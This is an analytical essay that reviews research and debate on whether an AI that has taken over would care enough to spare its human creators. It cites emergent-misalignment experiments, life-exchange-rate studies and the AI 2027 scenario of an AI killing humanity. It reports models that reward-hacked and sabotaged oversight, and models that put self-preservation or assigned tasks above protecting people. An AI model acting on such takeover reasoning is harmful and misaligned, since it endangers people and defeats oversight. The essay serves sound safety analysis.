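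Nadaf did something similar with a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and injecting them into the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, which may be why the misaligned answers disappeared.

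Different kinds of bad training data produce different kinds of bad model, which is evidence against a single villainous character behind them all. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern of misbehaviour varied with the data, and that no pattern matched the effect of any one feature. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security data, chose the aligned AI every time, though they also gave many harmful answers. The insecure-code version picked out its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time, but its own harmful ones only 14 per cent of the time.

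A model can evidently start doing harm without changing how it describes itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training helps predict how badly it will answer afterwards, so the original model seems to shape the retrained one.

None of this shows that care survives. A misaligned model may still describe itself as aligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that only 7 to 27 per cent of internal features shifted at all, but the features that bad training suppressed included some for empathetic language and for responding to a crisis. A partial shift could therefore still remove the features that matter to the creators.

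Costa and Vicente suggest that bad training also damages a model's ability to play any character well. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers in a given role became less consistent too. If they are right, some of the apparent malice is closer to incoherence, and so is poor evidence about what a coherent misaligned AI would want.

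On balance, a partial shift fits these models better than a complete change of character. It also fits the case most like a real accident, a model Wang and colleagues studied that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model had become more deceptive and more prone to sabotage oversight, and its villain feature was somewhat more active, but it scored zero on their main test of malice.

A better test of slight care would offer a misaligned model a choice between a trivial gain and saving a great many lives. Asking a model what it would do as ruler of the world can bring out hostility, but a model that sounds hostile in conversation might still choose to save the lives.

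### Choosing between lives

Forced choices come closer to measuring a weight. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving an OpenAI model from deletion, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because a model with no preference often just picks the same letter every time. They then fitted a score to each outcome. If outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

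P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in scores into a probability.

To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the scores for saving *N* people from each group, then calculated how many people from one group would score the same as a given number from another. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

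These ratios are less exact than they sound. If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*, so a modest gap in scores can become a large ratio. If *a* were 0.5, a gap of 1.15 on scores that run from roughly −3 to 3 would produce a rate of about ten to one.

Mazeika and colleagues checked the rankings by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation and phrasing, relabelling the options, and placing the question after long stretches of software code. The rankings stayed much the same, but every version still forced a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral middle, and the model rated lives from different countries equally. Without the neutral option, the hierarchy came back. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities also became much weaker when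 a reworded question made clear that the people would otherwise die, and Mazeika later reported that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

For slight care, it matters more that the models have exchange rates at all than what the disputed ratios are. Trading ten Americans for one Japanese person is unjust, but a model that does so still prefers saving more Americans to saving fewer, and a truly indifferent AI would have no such preference.

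It is less clear that these rankings motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found coherent rankings in seven newer models. Scores fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94 per cent of the others. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Most of these outcomes were lives saved in some group.

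Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since pieces written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. So the models made no extra effort for the people they had ranked highest, but they held back and wrote worse pieces when the prize would go to a harmful cause. That looks more like an aversion to taking part in harm than a wish for people to live, and it supports Carlsmith's hopes about motives that rule out certain actions more than Christiano's hopes about care.

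### When people stand in the way of the model's aims

*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of simulated emergencies that unfold over several turns. In 51 scenarios, the model has to give up its own existence to protect people. In one, it can stop an explosion in a plant with workers inside only by diverting power in a way that permanently destroys the model. In another 47 scenarios, protecting people means neglecting an assigned task, such as supplying power to industry while homes face a life-threatening shortage.

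A judge model assessed each system's reasoning and actions to determine whether it had consistently put people first. In the text-only version, the eight models did so in about 75 to 90 per cent of the self-sacrifice scenarios, where this meant accepting their own destruction, but in only 40 to 74 per cent of those where it meant dropping an assigned task. GPT-5 scored 84 and 74 per cent respectively. The gap fits Byrnes's worry about training that rewards getting things done, but the more immediate danger to people in the self-sacrifice scenarios may explain part of it. Many models that began by putting people first reversed their decision as the pressure rose.

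Such percentages are sensitive to wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined a claim that GPT-4o was less willing than a newer reasoning model to sacrifice one person for several in the trolley problem. Rewording the question removed the difference, and GPT-4o then gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

The emergencies also test for far more than slight care, because the model must fail at its job or cease to exist. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examined how a model's willingness to help depends on what it must give up, though it studied help for other AIs, not people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for another model's welfare when it had to give up less to help. If concern for people works the same way, a model that protects them in only 40 per cent of dilemmas where it has much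 to lose might protect them far more often when it has almost nothing to lose.

Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured apparent regard, which might come from something other than concern for the recipient. They also found that Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than they treated other models, and regard that depends on kinship would be a poor basis for sparing humans.

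### Values from borrowed characters

In 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, an account of how a language model comes to have values. In this account, a model learns to simulate many people and fictional characters while learning to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. This would explain emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such code favours a malicious character.

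In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers tested a related idea by fine-tuning models on third-person stories about humans. The stories gave no direct information about what the assistant is like, yet it took on some of the characters' traits, even ones as arbitrary as talking about crows in response to a trigger. Models seem to form the representations behind such traits early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers followed a small open model, OLMo-3, through its training on text and found that internal directions for personas, including an evil one, appear near the start and stay stable.

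*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says the assistant may be a patchwork of fragments from many speakers and might value things its developers never intended. This is a worry about alignment, but it also fits Christiano's picture of a messy mind. However, the fragments come from one body of text and one round of selection, so they are far from independent.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of Heaven and Hell did not rule out a bias towards what people praise, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers some evidence of such a bias. The leading models' value profiles mostly fall outside the human range, but they are closest to the edge of that range that is most socially approved. The models have at least learned which values people approve of, though it is easier to profess those values than to act on them.

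Values that an AI takes on by playing a character may also be easy to lose. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), instructions to play a different character changed which tasks the model Gemma-3-27B preferred. If an AI's care for its creators belongs to the assistant character and not to the network as a whole, the AI could stop caring about them when it stops playing the assistant.

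Compassion for animals is a useful parallel because developers seldom reward it, just as nobody would be rewarding an AI for kindness to humans after a takeover. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that later training eroded compassion for animals that researchers had added midway through a model's training, and that the loss depended on the subject matter of the later training. Values from earlier in training may last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. Even so, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on extra examples of well-behaved AI became misaligned after bad fine-tuning, just as the other models did.

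### How far the results carry

Byrnes could accept all of these results and still expect a ruthless superintelligence, because his argument is about systems that have gone far beyond their human data. Most of these experiments examine a language model as released or after brief fine-tuning. They can't show what a far more capable successor would still care about after pursuing its own projects for a long time and revising its goals. Such a system would also be better at telling a test from a real decision, so its good conduct in tests would be weaker evidence.

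The experiments therefore bear mainly on how likely care is if the first AI able to take over still gets its values largely from human characters. Let *r* be the chance that it does, and suppose a reader starts with a 50 per cent chance of care in that case and 5 per cent otherwise. The work on borrowed characters is a reason to raise the 50 per cent, while the malicious answers, the loss of empathetic features and the failure of rankings to motivate effort are reasons to lower it. The evidence seems to support a net rise to about 60 per cent at most. If *r* is one half, that raises the overall chance of care from 27.5 to 32.5 per cent. If *r* is one in ten, as someone persuaded by Byrnes might think, it raises the chance from 9.5 to 10.5 per cent. An experiment that tracked a model's concern for people through long reinforcement learning on unrelated goals could change both readers' estimates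 more, because it would provide evidence about *r*, on which they disagree.

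## Would the care protect the creators as they are?

An AI that cares a little about humans might still not protect the humans who built it. It might care about the survival of the species, about human pleasure, or about creatures that resemble people and suit it better. The probability *p*₂ is the chance that, if an AI does care a little about humans, this care protects its actual creators in a form they would accept as survival.

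Human attitudes to animals have the same gap. Under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the post where he and Christiano argued about kindness, one commenter loathed factory farming and would have spent a large fraction of their resources to end it. They wished chickens well, but would "not bat an eyelid" at a future without them. This person has far more than a trillionth of kindness towards chickens. They presumably wouldn't kill a contented hen for no reason, but they also see no reason to keep chickens in existence. An AI that felt the same way about people might let everyone alive live out their lives in comfort, but see no reason for more people to exist.

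### The many ways to care a little

An AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences still has to decide what satisfying them means. Soares pointed out that it might simply grant wishes, in which case perhaps only the most careful people would stay alive and well. He also asked whether it would let a baby grow up, given that the baby has no wish to be an adult. The AI could act on what people say they want, on what their behaviour reveals, or on what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls the last of these, combined across humanity, coherent extrapolated volition. Soares thinks that people would end up well only if the AI aimed at something like this, and that it is a narrow target among the alternatives. He accepts that the AI could work out what people would want on reflection, but doubts that this is what it would happen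 to care about.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky restate the argument by listing ways an AI might understand a preference for "free people getting what they want". The first two columns below follow their list, and the last applies the test of whether the creators would accept the result as survival.

| What the AI does | What follows | Is it survival? |
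|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, with no safeguards | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Separates people and rations their wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives | For some |
| Satisfies all apparent preferences in a small habitable world | Spite and vengeance fill the world with cruelty | Yes, a grim one |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | The rules chafe as people grow wiser over tens of thousands of years | Yes |
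| Lets people change but steers the changes | They turn into something that suits the AI | At first |
| Counts nearly all animals as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes | Probably not |
| Digitises everyone and leaves them alone | Whoever first masters the simulated world rules it permanently | For those who accept uploads |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions, and conclude that very few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future. The examples support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that everyone dies. People ruled forever by the values of the 2020s would lose a great deal but still be alive. So would people in the most extreme example, where an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty repeats the same best day forever.

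One commenter in 2023 thought that almost any measure of human wishes would pick up the wish not to die, or at least not to die out as a species, because it is so simple and deeply ingrained. This seems right, but an AI could keep the species from dying out while saving only a few people, as a zoo can save a species with a few dozen animals.

### When something nearby looks better

An AI can withhold even a trillionth of its resources from its creators if it prefers a similar use for them. Soares gives the example of fish, whom he would rather teach friendship than give what they want. In his example of a young alien species, he expected Christiano to suggest making two copies of the civilisation, satisfying one and teaching the other, and said he was sceptical.

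Suppose an AI has set aside some resources for people. Let *a* be the value it gets from spending them on the creators as they are, and *b* the value it gets from spending them on an altered version. If *b* is greater than *a*, it alters them. The size of the budget doesn't affect this comparison, so an AI with a millionth of its resources to spend may treat its creators no better than one with a trillionth. The creators are safe only if the AI also minds acting against their wishes. If *o* is how much it minds, it leaves them as they are when

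*a* + *o* > *b*.

Other preferences can raise *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the human wish to preserve nature. They think people wouldn't preserve it unchanged if they could do whatever they liked. People might get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and might change larvae that eat their way through living animals so that they anaesthetize the animals first, if they allowed such larvae to exist at all. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

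Very weak care is especially vulnerable to this. An AI that puts a trillionth of its weight on what people want, and a billionth on their being quiet, has a thousand times as much reason to quieten them as to respect their objections. A trillionth might be enough for the AI to give people a shelter, but not enough to stop it from changing them inside it. If the AI has no preference about how people should be, though, it has no reason to edit them, and even a very small *o* is enough.

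### Asking the people concerned

Christiano replied that people usually try something else when a creature hates their help, which in effect makes *o* a normal part of kindness. He allowed that some utilitarians, if they didn't stop to reflect, might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder. He thought this was an unusual feature of utilitarians, and that most people would consult the beneficiaries, learn that they didn't want such help, and not impose it.

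Christiano reversed Soares's alien example by imagining the weaker species debating its prospects before the humans arrive. One alien hopes that the humans, who gain nothing from murder and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will impose changes about as bad as death. Christiano expects the hopeful alien to be right, because attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, and an agent doesn't need a theory of extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone.

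Soares answered that he was more worried about creatures without very consistent preferences, who endorse each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, than about creatures who hate the help. He noted that plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another participant asked why a helper afraid of ruining the aliens wouldn't just leave them alone and give them no power or wisdom at all. This participant also thought that "doing right by" a person means doing what that person would mean by that phrase, so caring about people's wishes already includes caring about how they would revise those wishes.

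Yudkowsky and Soares grant part of this in a footnote. They think nobody could list every human value and load the list into a machine. But an AI could in principle have a goal that refers to humanity and to whatever "those creatures are trying to do", so its makers wouldn't need the list. They doubt that anyone could give an AI such a goal with current training methods. Still, the footnote weakens the argument from the number of possible readings. Most of the complexity of human wishes is in the humans, and an AI that defers to them doesn't need to contain it. Its deference could still take several forms, but most of them would rule out killing people who ask to live.

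Asking people for consent has its limits when the AI asking is much more intelligent than they are. In *Ant-aligned humans*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with their interests. He expects a superintelligent AI to have options that no human could have imagined and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. Ants couldn't meaningfully consent to a motorway, and people might be no more able to consent to what the AI proposes. This makes leaving people alone look more attractive, since it is the one proposal they would certainly understand. But the AI would have to limit its industry, which would otherwise overheat the planet.

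### How far Soares moved

At first, Soares guessed that care could take so many forms that AIs wouldn't even warp people into unrecognisable states, and that people would instead end up dead, except perhaps for copies sold to distant aliens. The exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people and warp them, though he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude. He also said he would think about the possibility that an AI would confine humanity and then give people power before they had wisdom, so that they wrecked their own civilisation.

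He still didn't accept the claim Christiano most wanted him to accept, that many of the minds people might build would do right by weak agents in a way the agents would find reasonable. He could believe that many such minds would care slightly about satisfying weak agents in some sense, but he was much more sceptical of this stronger claim. In 2025 he told Greenblatt that any weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them, and that the result probably wouldn't be good even if they were. The supplement is closer to his original position, since he and Yudkowsky expect that events will never start down this path.

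Soares's move should raise the estimate of *p*₂ only slightly. An AI that warps people into something they would dread becoming hasn't spared them. But the AI has to keep people in order to warp them, and some changes would be mild enough for them to live with.

### Whether care keeps its object under reflection

Habryka's objection applies even to an AI that starts out with the right kind of care. He thought it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would value what existing beings want. But he expected concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" to stop making sense once a far more capable mind optimised hard for them. The idea of a god had stopped making sense to him in the same way. He expected the same to happen to the human wish for a continuous stream of consciousness once people can copy themselves and edit their memories.

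Kindness might then change so that it no longer protects living people. An AI could decide that existing beings deserve no more consideration than possible ones, and replace the living with better beings. It might also direct its kindness towards an idealised human. Habryka speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. He expected his own kindness to change in a similar way, and thought he would more likely than not end up giving no special consideration to whoever was alive in 2022.

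Christiano pointed out that this prediction applies to people as much as to AIs, and he didn't believe it. He doubted that humanity would give up 99 per cent of its kindness to existing beings if it had enough time to think. He said that strict impartiality between existing and possible creatures is characteristic of utilitarianism and very rare elsewhere. Another commenter took Habryka to be saying that humans would, on reflection, choose their own extinction to free up resources, even if some of them wanted to live, and found that implausible. Habryka thought this missed his point, which was that nobody yet knows how they would care about others after a great deal of reflection, and that different minds would end up caring in very different ways.

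The main reply to Habryka is that an agent with some kindness would avoid revising itself in ways it found horrifying. Habryka answered that the AI's reflection would horrify him but not the AI. He gave the example of people in the effective altruism movement who have reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. Their reasoning seemed fine to them, but it horrifies him.

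A third participant questioned whether an AI would treat care as something to maximise. "A nice person isn't being maximally nice", they wrote, and doesn't wish to be. A concept breaks down when an agent searches for the most extreme thing that fits it. A kind motive that merely influences which plans the agent considers and which new concepts it adopts is much less likely to cause this.

The steering reply works well against sudden changes but less well against gradual ones. An AI could approve of every small revision and still reach a result that its original care would have led it to reject, as Soares fears people would if they were granted wishes. Care with a trillionth of the weight would also have little influence over the revision unless the result made no difference to the AI's other goals. If AIs think fast enough, the revision could also be over before anyone's fate is decided.

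Habryka's comparison with gods seems to overstate the danger, though, since the creators exist. People have learned that tables are mostly empty space, and they still put plates on them. A person who wants to go on living is more like the table than the god, since a better theory of wanting wouldn't show that the person doesn't exist. If the AI's care was ever for that person, the person would probably still be there to care about. Habryka's worry about idealised humans seems much stronger when the AI has only a vaguer fondness for humanity, which isn't tied to particular people.

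An AI might also make commitments before it has finished reflecting, so a preference that wouldn't survive reflection could still greatly affect what happens. One commenter expected many humans and aliens to commit early, even though it is probably unwise.

### Boundaries instead of preferences

Some of these difficulties come from asking the AI to satisfy anyone. One participant in the 2023 thread proposed starting from strict non-intervention. The AI would treat a person and their surroundings as a closed computation, give it some computing power, and let it run. The next step would be to work out which outside influences could reach the person without corrupting them. The participant thought the language of preferences was wrong for this because it is about intervening and capturing all the available value, while the aim should be to offer people acceptable options without manipulating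 them.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes how much of ordinary human ethics already respects people as they are. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.) He pictures a law-abiding sect of humans whose one quirk is filling their garages and back gardens with paperclips. Neighbours may think this a waste, but a liberal society lets people do what they like with their own property, within limits. In theory, though, a utilitarian with enough power would replace human bodies with whatever produces the most pleasure from the same matter, much as Clippy would replace them with paperclips.

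Carlsmith thinks the worry that AIs will kill everyone is mainly about this kind of restraint, and much less about what the AIs want to do with spare matter. An agent can want a strange universe and still leave other people's bodies and homes alone. His example is an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens, whose society he would want to change. Yudkowsky supposed that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't slaughter them all on his way out, and Fridman eventually agreed.

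Small mistakes do less damage in an AI's boundaries than in its goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that a very powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would probably create a world with almost no value to humans, unless those goals also gave real weight to something exactly right. But he thinks motives for rejecting certain actions can be much less exact. Image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool any person, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses. Similarly, an AI would only need to reject the harmful actions it gets the chance to take. However, Carlsmith's hopes rest mainly on AIs of intermediate ability, and an AI that had already taken over would get the chance to take almost any action.

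Respecting boundaries also requires deciding where they lie. An AI could leave every human body untouched and still freeze everyone by taking all the sunlight. Carlsmith lists similar puzzles, such as whether wild animals own their territory and when outsiders may step in to stop abuse inside someone else's home. He doesn't claim that the human answers are natural enough for many other kinds of agent to reach them. The AI would also have a strong reason to interfere if people inside the boundary could build a rival AI. Respect for boundaries is probably a simpler target than satisfying preferences well, but it keeps people alive only if it covers what they depend on as well as their bodies.

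### Corgis and wolves

The clearest published example of care that fails the people it is directed at is the ending of AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Kokotajlo has since moved its dates later, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but the reasoning in the ending doesn't depend on the dates.

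In one of the story's endings, an American company keeps racing a Chinese rival even though its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its goals. Within the successor's collective of copies, a century passes in the six months to mid-2028. In 2029 the successor makes a deal with the Chinese AI, and the two AIs arrange for a joint replacement, Consensus-1, to be built. It inherits the distorted values of both. For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the remaining humans. Then it decides they are in the way and kills them with biological weapons and drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans for study or possible revival.

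But Consensus-1 fills office-like rooms on Earth with human-like bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". The creatures look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything, "since that satisfies some of Agent-4's drives".

The care behind this ending is a liking for human-like approval, which could plausibly have come from training that rewarded an AI for work that people approved of. The living humans are a poor way to satisfy it, because they get bored, complain and want things for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Its Favorite Things*, another page of their supplement, that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that seems to include getting human approval. In the terms used above, *b* is greater than *a*, and *o* is zero or close to it. With a larger budget, the AI would have made more of the creatures and still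 not saved any humans.

The stored scans suggest a different motive, perhaps curiosity or a wish to keep its options open. They would count as survival only if the AI ran them and the people concerned accepted the result.

One reader asked why an AI that wanted something human-shaped would kill the humans and build replacements instead of just taking away their power. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had chosen a fairly grim outcome, in which concern for living humans was either absent or weak enough to be overridden. An AI with a purely aggregative morality, which adds up the good in the universe, would kill everyone to speed up its industry by 0.01 per cent. An AI with rules against killing might find a loophole, such as treating the deaths as an unforeseen side effect of deploying its successor. But the author also thought it quite plausible that AIs like these would care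 about existing humans in the right ways and keep almost all of them alive, perhaps with decent though very strange lives.

The comparison with dogs suggests a slower way to reach the same result. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes how breeders made most dogs meek and friendly by ruthlessly selecting against aggression. An AI could do this to people without killing anyone, by influencing who has children and how those children grow up. Everyone alive at the takeover might live out a full life, and their descendants a few centuries later might approve of everything. Greenblatt's rule about alteration without consent doesn't clearly cover this, because no individual is altered. The original creators would count as spared, but most of them would surely object if they knew what would happen to their descendants.

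People can also object to being kept at all. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets, and argues that nobody should want this, however kind the owner. That is a strong reason not to build such an AI, but most people would rather be a pet than dead, so it doesn't bear much on *p*₂.

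### Setting the probability

The origin of an AI's care affects its form, so it is better to ask where the care came from than to count the forms it could take. Six bad readings and one good one don't make the chance of a good outcome one in seven, and counting possible goals was a mistake earlier for the same reason. Care that an AI picked up by imitating people is fairly likely to include the human habit of asking first. Care that grew out of rewards for pleasing people could easily turn into a liking for pleased people, as in AI 2027. Care that arose by accident could be about almost anything.

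Suppose, for illustration, that existing care came from imitation in half of cases, from reward in a third and by accident in a sixth, and that the chances of it protecting the actual creators are 60, 25 and 10 per cent respectively. The average is 40 per cent. If protective care also has a 75 per cent chance of staying directed at them after the AI reflects on its values, *p*₂ is 30 per cent. The 75 per cent accounts only for reflection changing what the AI cares about, because the estimate of whether care arises already includes the chance that reflection removes it. Someone who agrees with Habryka might lower the 75 per cent to 10, which gives 4 per cent. Someone closer to Christiano might choose 90, 60 and 30 per cent for the three origins and 90 per cent for reflection, which gives 63 per cent.

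Greenblatt has guessed that an AI has roughly a 50 per cent chance of being slightly kind in the sense needed to want to keep humans alive. His estimate covers both this question and the previous one, so even a reader who is certain that some care would arise needs a *p*₂ of about 50 per cent to agree with him.

Yudkowsky and Soares think most people's estimates are too high because they imagine the kind of care a human would have. When people hear that an AI cares a little about them, they don't think of the bad readings, because they are used to dealing with other humans, who share an enormous number of their values. They picture something like a rich, busy relative. That picture is a reasonable guide to care that an AI copied from people, but a much less reasonable one to care that came from reward or accident. A reader who pictures the relative in every case might give care from each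 of the three origins a 90 per cent chance of protecting the creators. With the same three in four for reflection, *p*₂ would be about 68 per cent, more than twice the 30 per cent reached by treating the origins separately.

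## Would slight care cover the cost of sparing them?

Suppose that an AI cares about its actual creators and would leave them in a form they accept as survival. It still spares them only if *w*, the largest share of its resources it would give up for their sake, is greater than *c*, the share it must give up to spare them. The probability of this is *p*₃. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that *c* is tiny. But a tiny share of the reachable universe contains a great many stars, and whether an AI would mind losing them depends on how it values very large quantities.

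### The price in sunlight

An AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors can leave a gap to light the Earth. To find how much energy it loses through the gap, picture a sphere centred on the Sun and passing through the Earth. If the Earth is at a distance *d*, the sphere has an area of 4π*d*², and the Sun's light falls evenly on all of it. The Earth, with radius *R*, catches the light that falls on a disc of area π*R*². Its share is therefore

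π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

The Earth's radius is about 6.37 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky's billionaire is the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, and the $77 he won't give a stranger is the same share of his $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky adds that it wouldn't help if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, because he would run out of money before he reached three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

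In the comments on a copy of the post *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one reader pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times as much as $77. So he does spend money on strangers, though no particular stranger can count on receiving any. Another reader suggested supposing that you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over against your will and built it up to make $170 billion a year. You then ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. This reader expected the real Arnault to agree. This comparison seems closer to the creators' position, since they would be asking to keep something they already had. A sceptic answered that humans would be only one of an advanced AI's many predecessors, and that if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier generation of AI would want one too.

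The comparison shows that a low price doesn't create a motive, but not what an AI would do if it had a faint one and so little to lose. (Yudkowsky argues separately that humans couldn't earn their sunlight by trade.)

How much the AI would give up also depends on what it provides. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts in total, roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. But an AI might want the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the energy locked up in a computer's mass limits how fast it can calculate. It predicts that a superintelligent AI would turn at least half of the Sun into machines, probably within 10,000 years and perhaps much sooner. People would then need artificial light or another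 star. Greenblatt thinks that even giving people a whole star, if the AI did so a few decades after the takeover, would take a negligible share of its resources, far less than 10⁻²⁰.

### The price in time

A patient AI, one that doesn't mind when it gets its resources as long as it gets them, would lose more from delay than from leaving the Earth its sunlight. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so every year a few more galaxies move permanently out of reach. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg found in *Eternity in Six Hours* that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Letting sunlight through to the Earth would delay that launch by about ten microseconds. Slowing down industry on Earth so that its heat doesn't kill people could delay it by months.

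Greenblatt says an AI could keep the delay short by expanding at full speed until it could build shelters for everyone, slowing down only while it moved people in, and then carrying on. He expects this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. If the AI instead left the Earth habitable and expanded more in space, he expects a delay of under three years and probably under one. In his notes, he estimates that either option would use less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and that uploading people would use closer to a trillionth.

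Published astronomy supports most of this. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving the Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Since volume goes with the cube of the radius, the fraction of the volume lost each year is

3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

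Ord rounds this to one part in five billion and estimates that about three galaxies out of 20 billion become unreachable each year. The table applies his rate to Greenblatt's delays.

| What the AI provides | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters, likely case | One month | 1.5 in 100 billion |
| Shelters, slow case | One year | 1.8 in ten billion |
| A habitable Earth, slow case | Three years | 5.5 in ten billion |

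An AI would have to wait about five and a half years to lose a billionth, so Greenblatt's upper limit holds for both shelters and the Earth. His figure for uploads, a trillionth, is shakier because it corresponds to a delay of only two days, which isn't long for scanning eight billion brains. He says in a comment that scanning people seems to take about as long as sheltering them. If so, an AI would save little by choosing uploads, and one that cared enough to upload people would usually care enough, or nearly enough, to keep them in their bodies.

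Figures from two other sources imply a similar rate. According to Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*, about 160 billion stars become unreachable every year. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Dividing the first number by the second gives one part in 12.5 billion a year, a little under half of Ord's rate.

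Estimates of how many galaxies an AI could reach differ much more. *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* gives Armstrong and Sandberg's figures as 116 million for probes travelling at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent of it. But Ord finds that a given delay loses nearly the same proportion of the reachable galaxies at any speed above 2 per cent of light speed, because a slower probe travels less far but also loses less distance by leaving late. He also warns that the limits depend on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of space is not accelerating, a delay might not put any galaxies out of reach.

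One sceptic wondered whether Greenblatt had underestimated the delay. An AI that spared the Earth would have to build its first collectors from the Moon and then Mercury, instead of taking the Earth apart at once. This could well add years, but even a ten-year delay would lose only about two billionths. Christiano had earlier guessed a delay of about a month, and thought that people who share Soares's expectations should predict hours or days. The faster pessimists expect an AI's industry to grow, the less they should expect it to give up by sparing people. Guarding the survivors wouldn't add much either. Someone replying to Soares's 2023 post estimated that several superintelligent guards for every person wouldn't need much energy compared with the person's own body.

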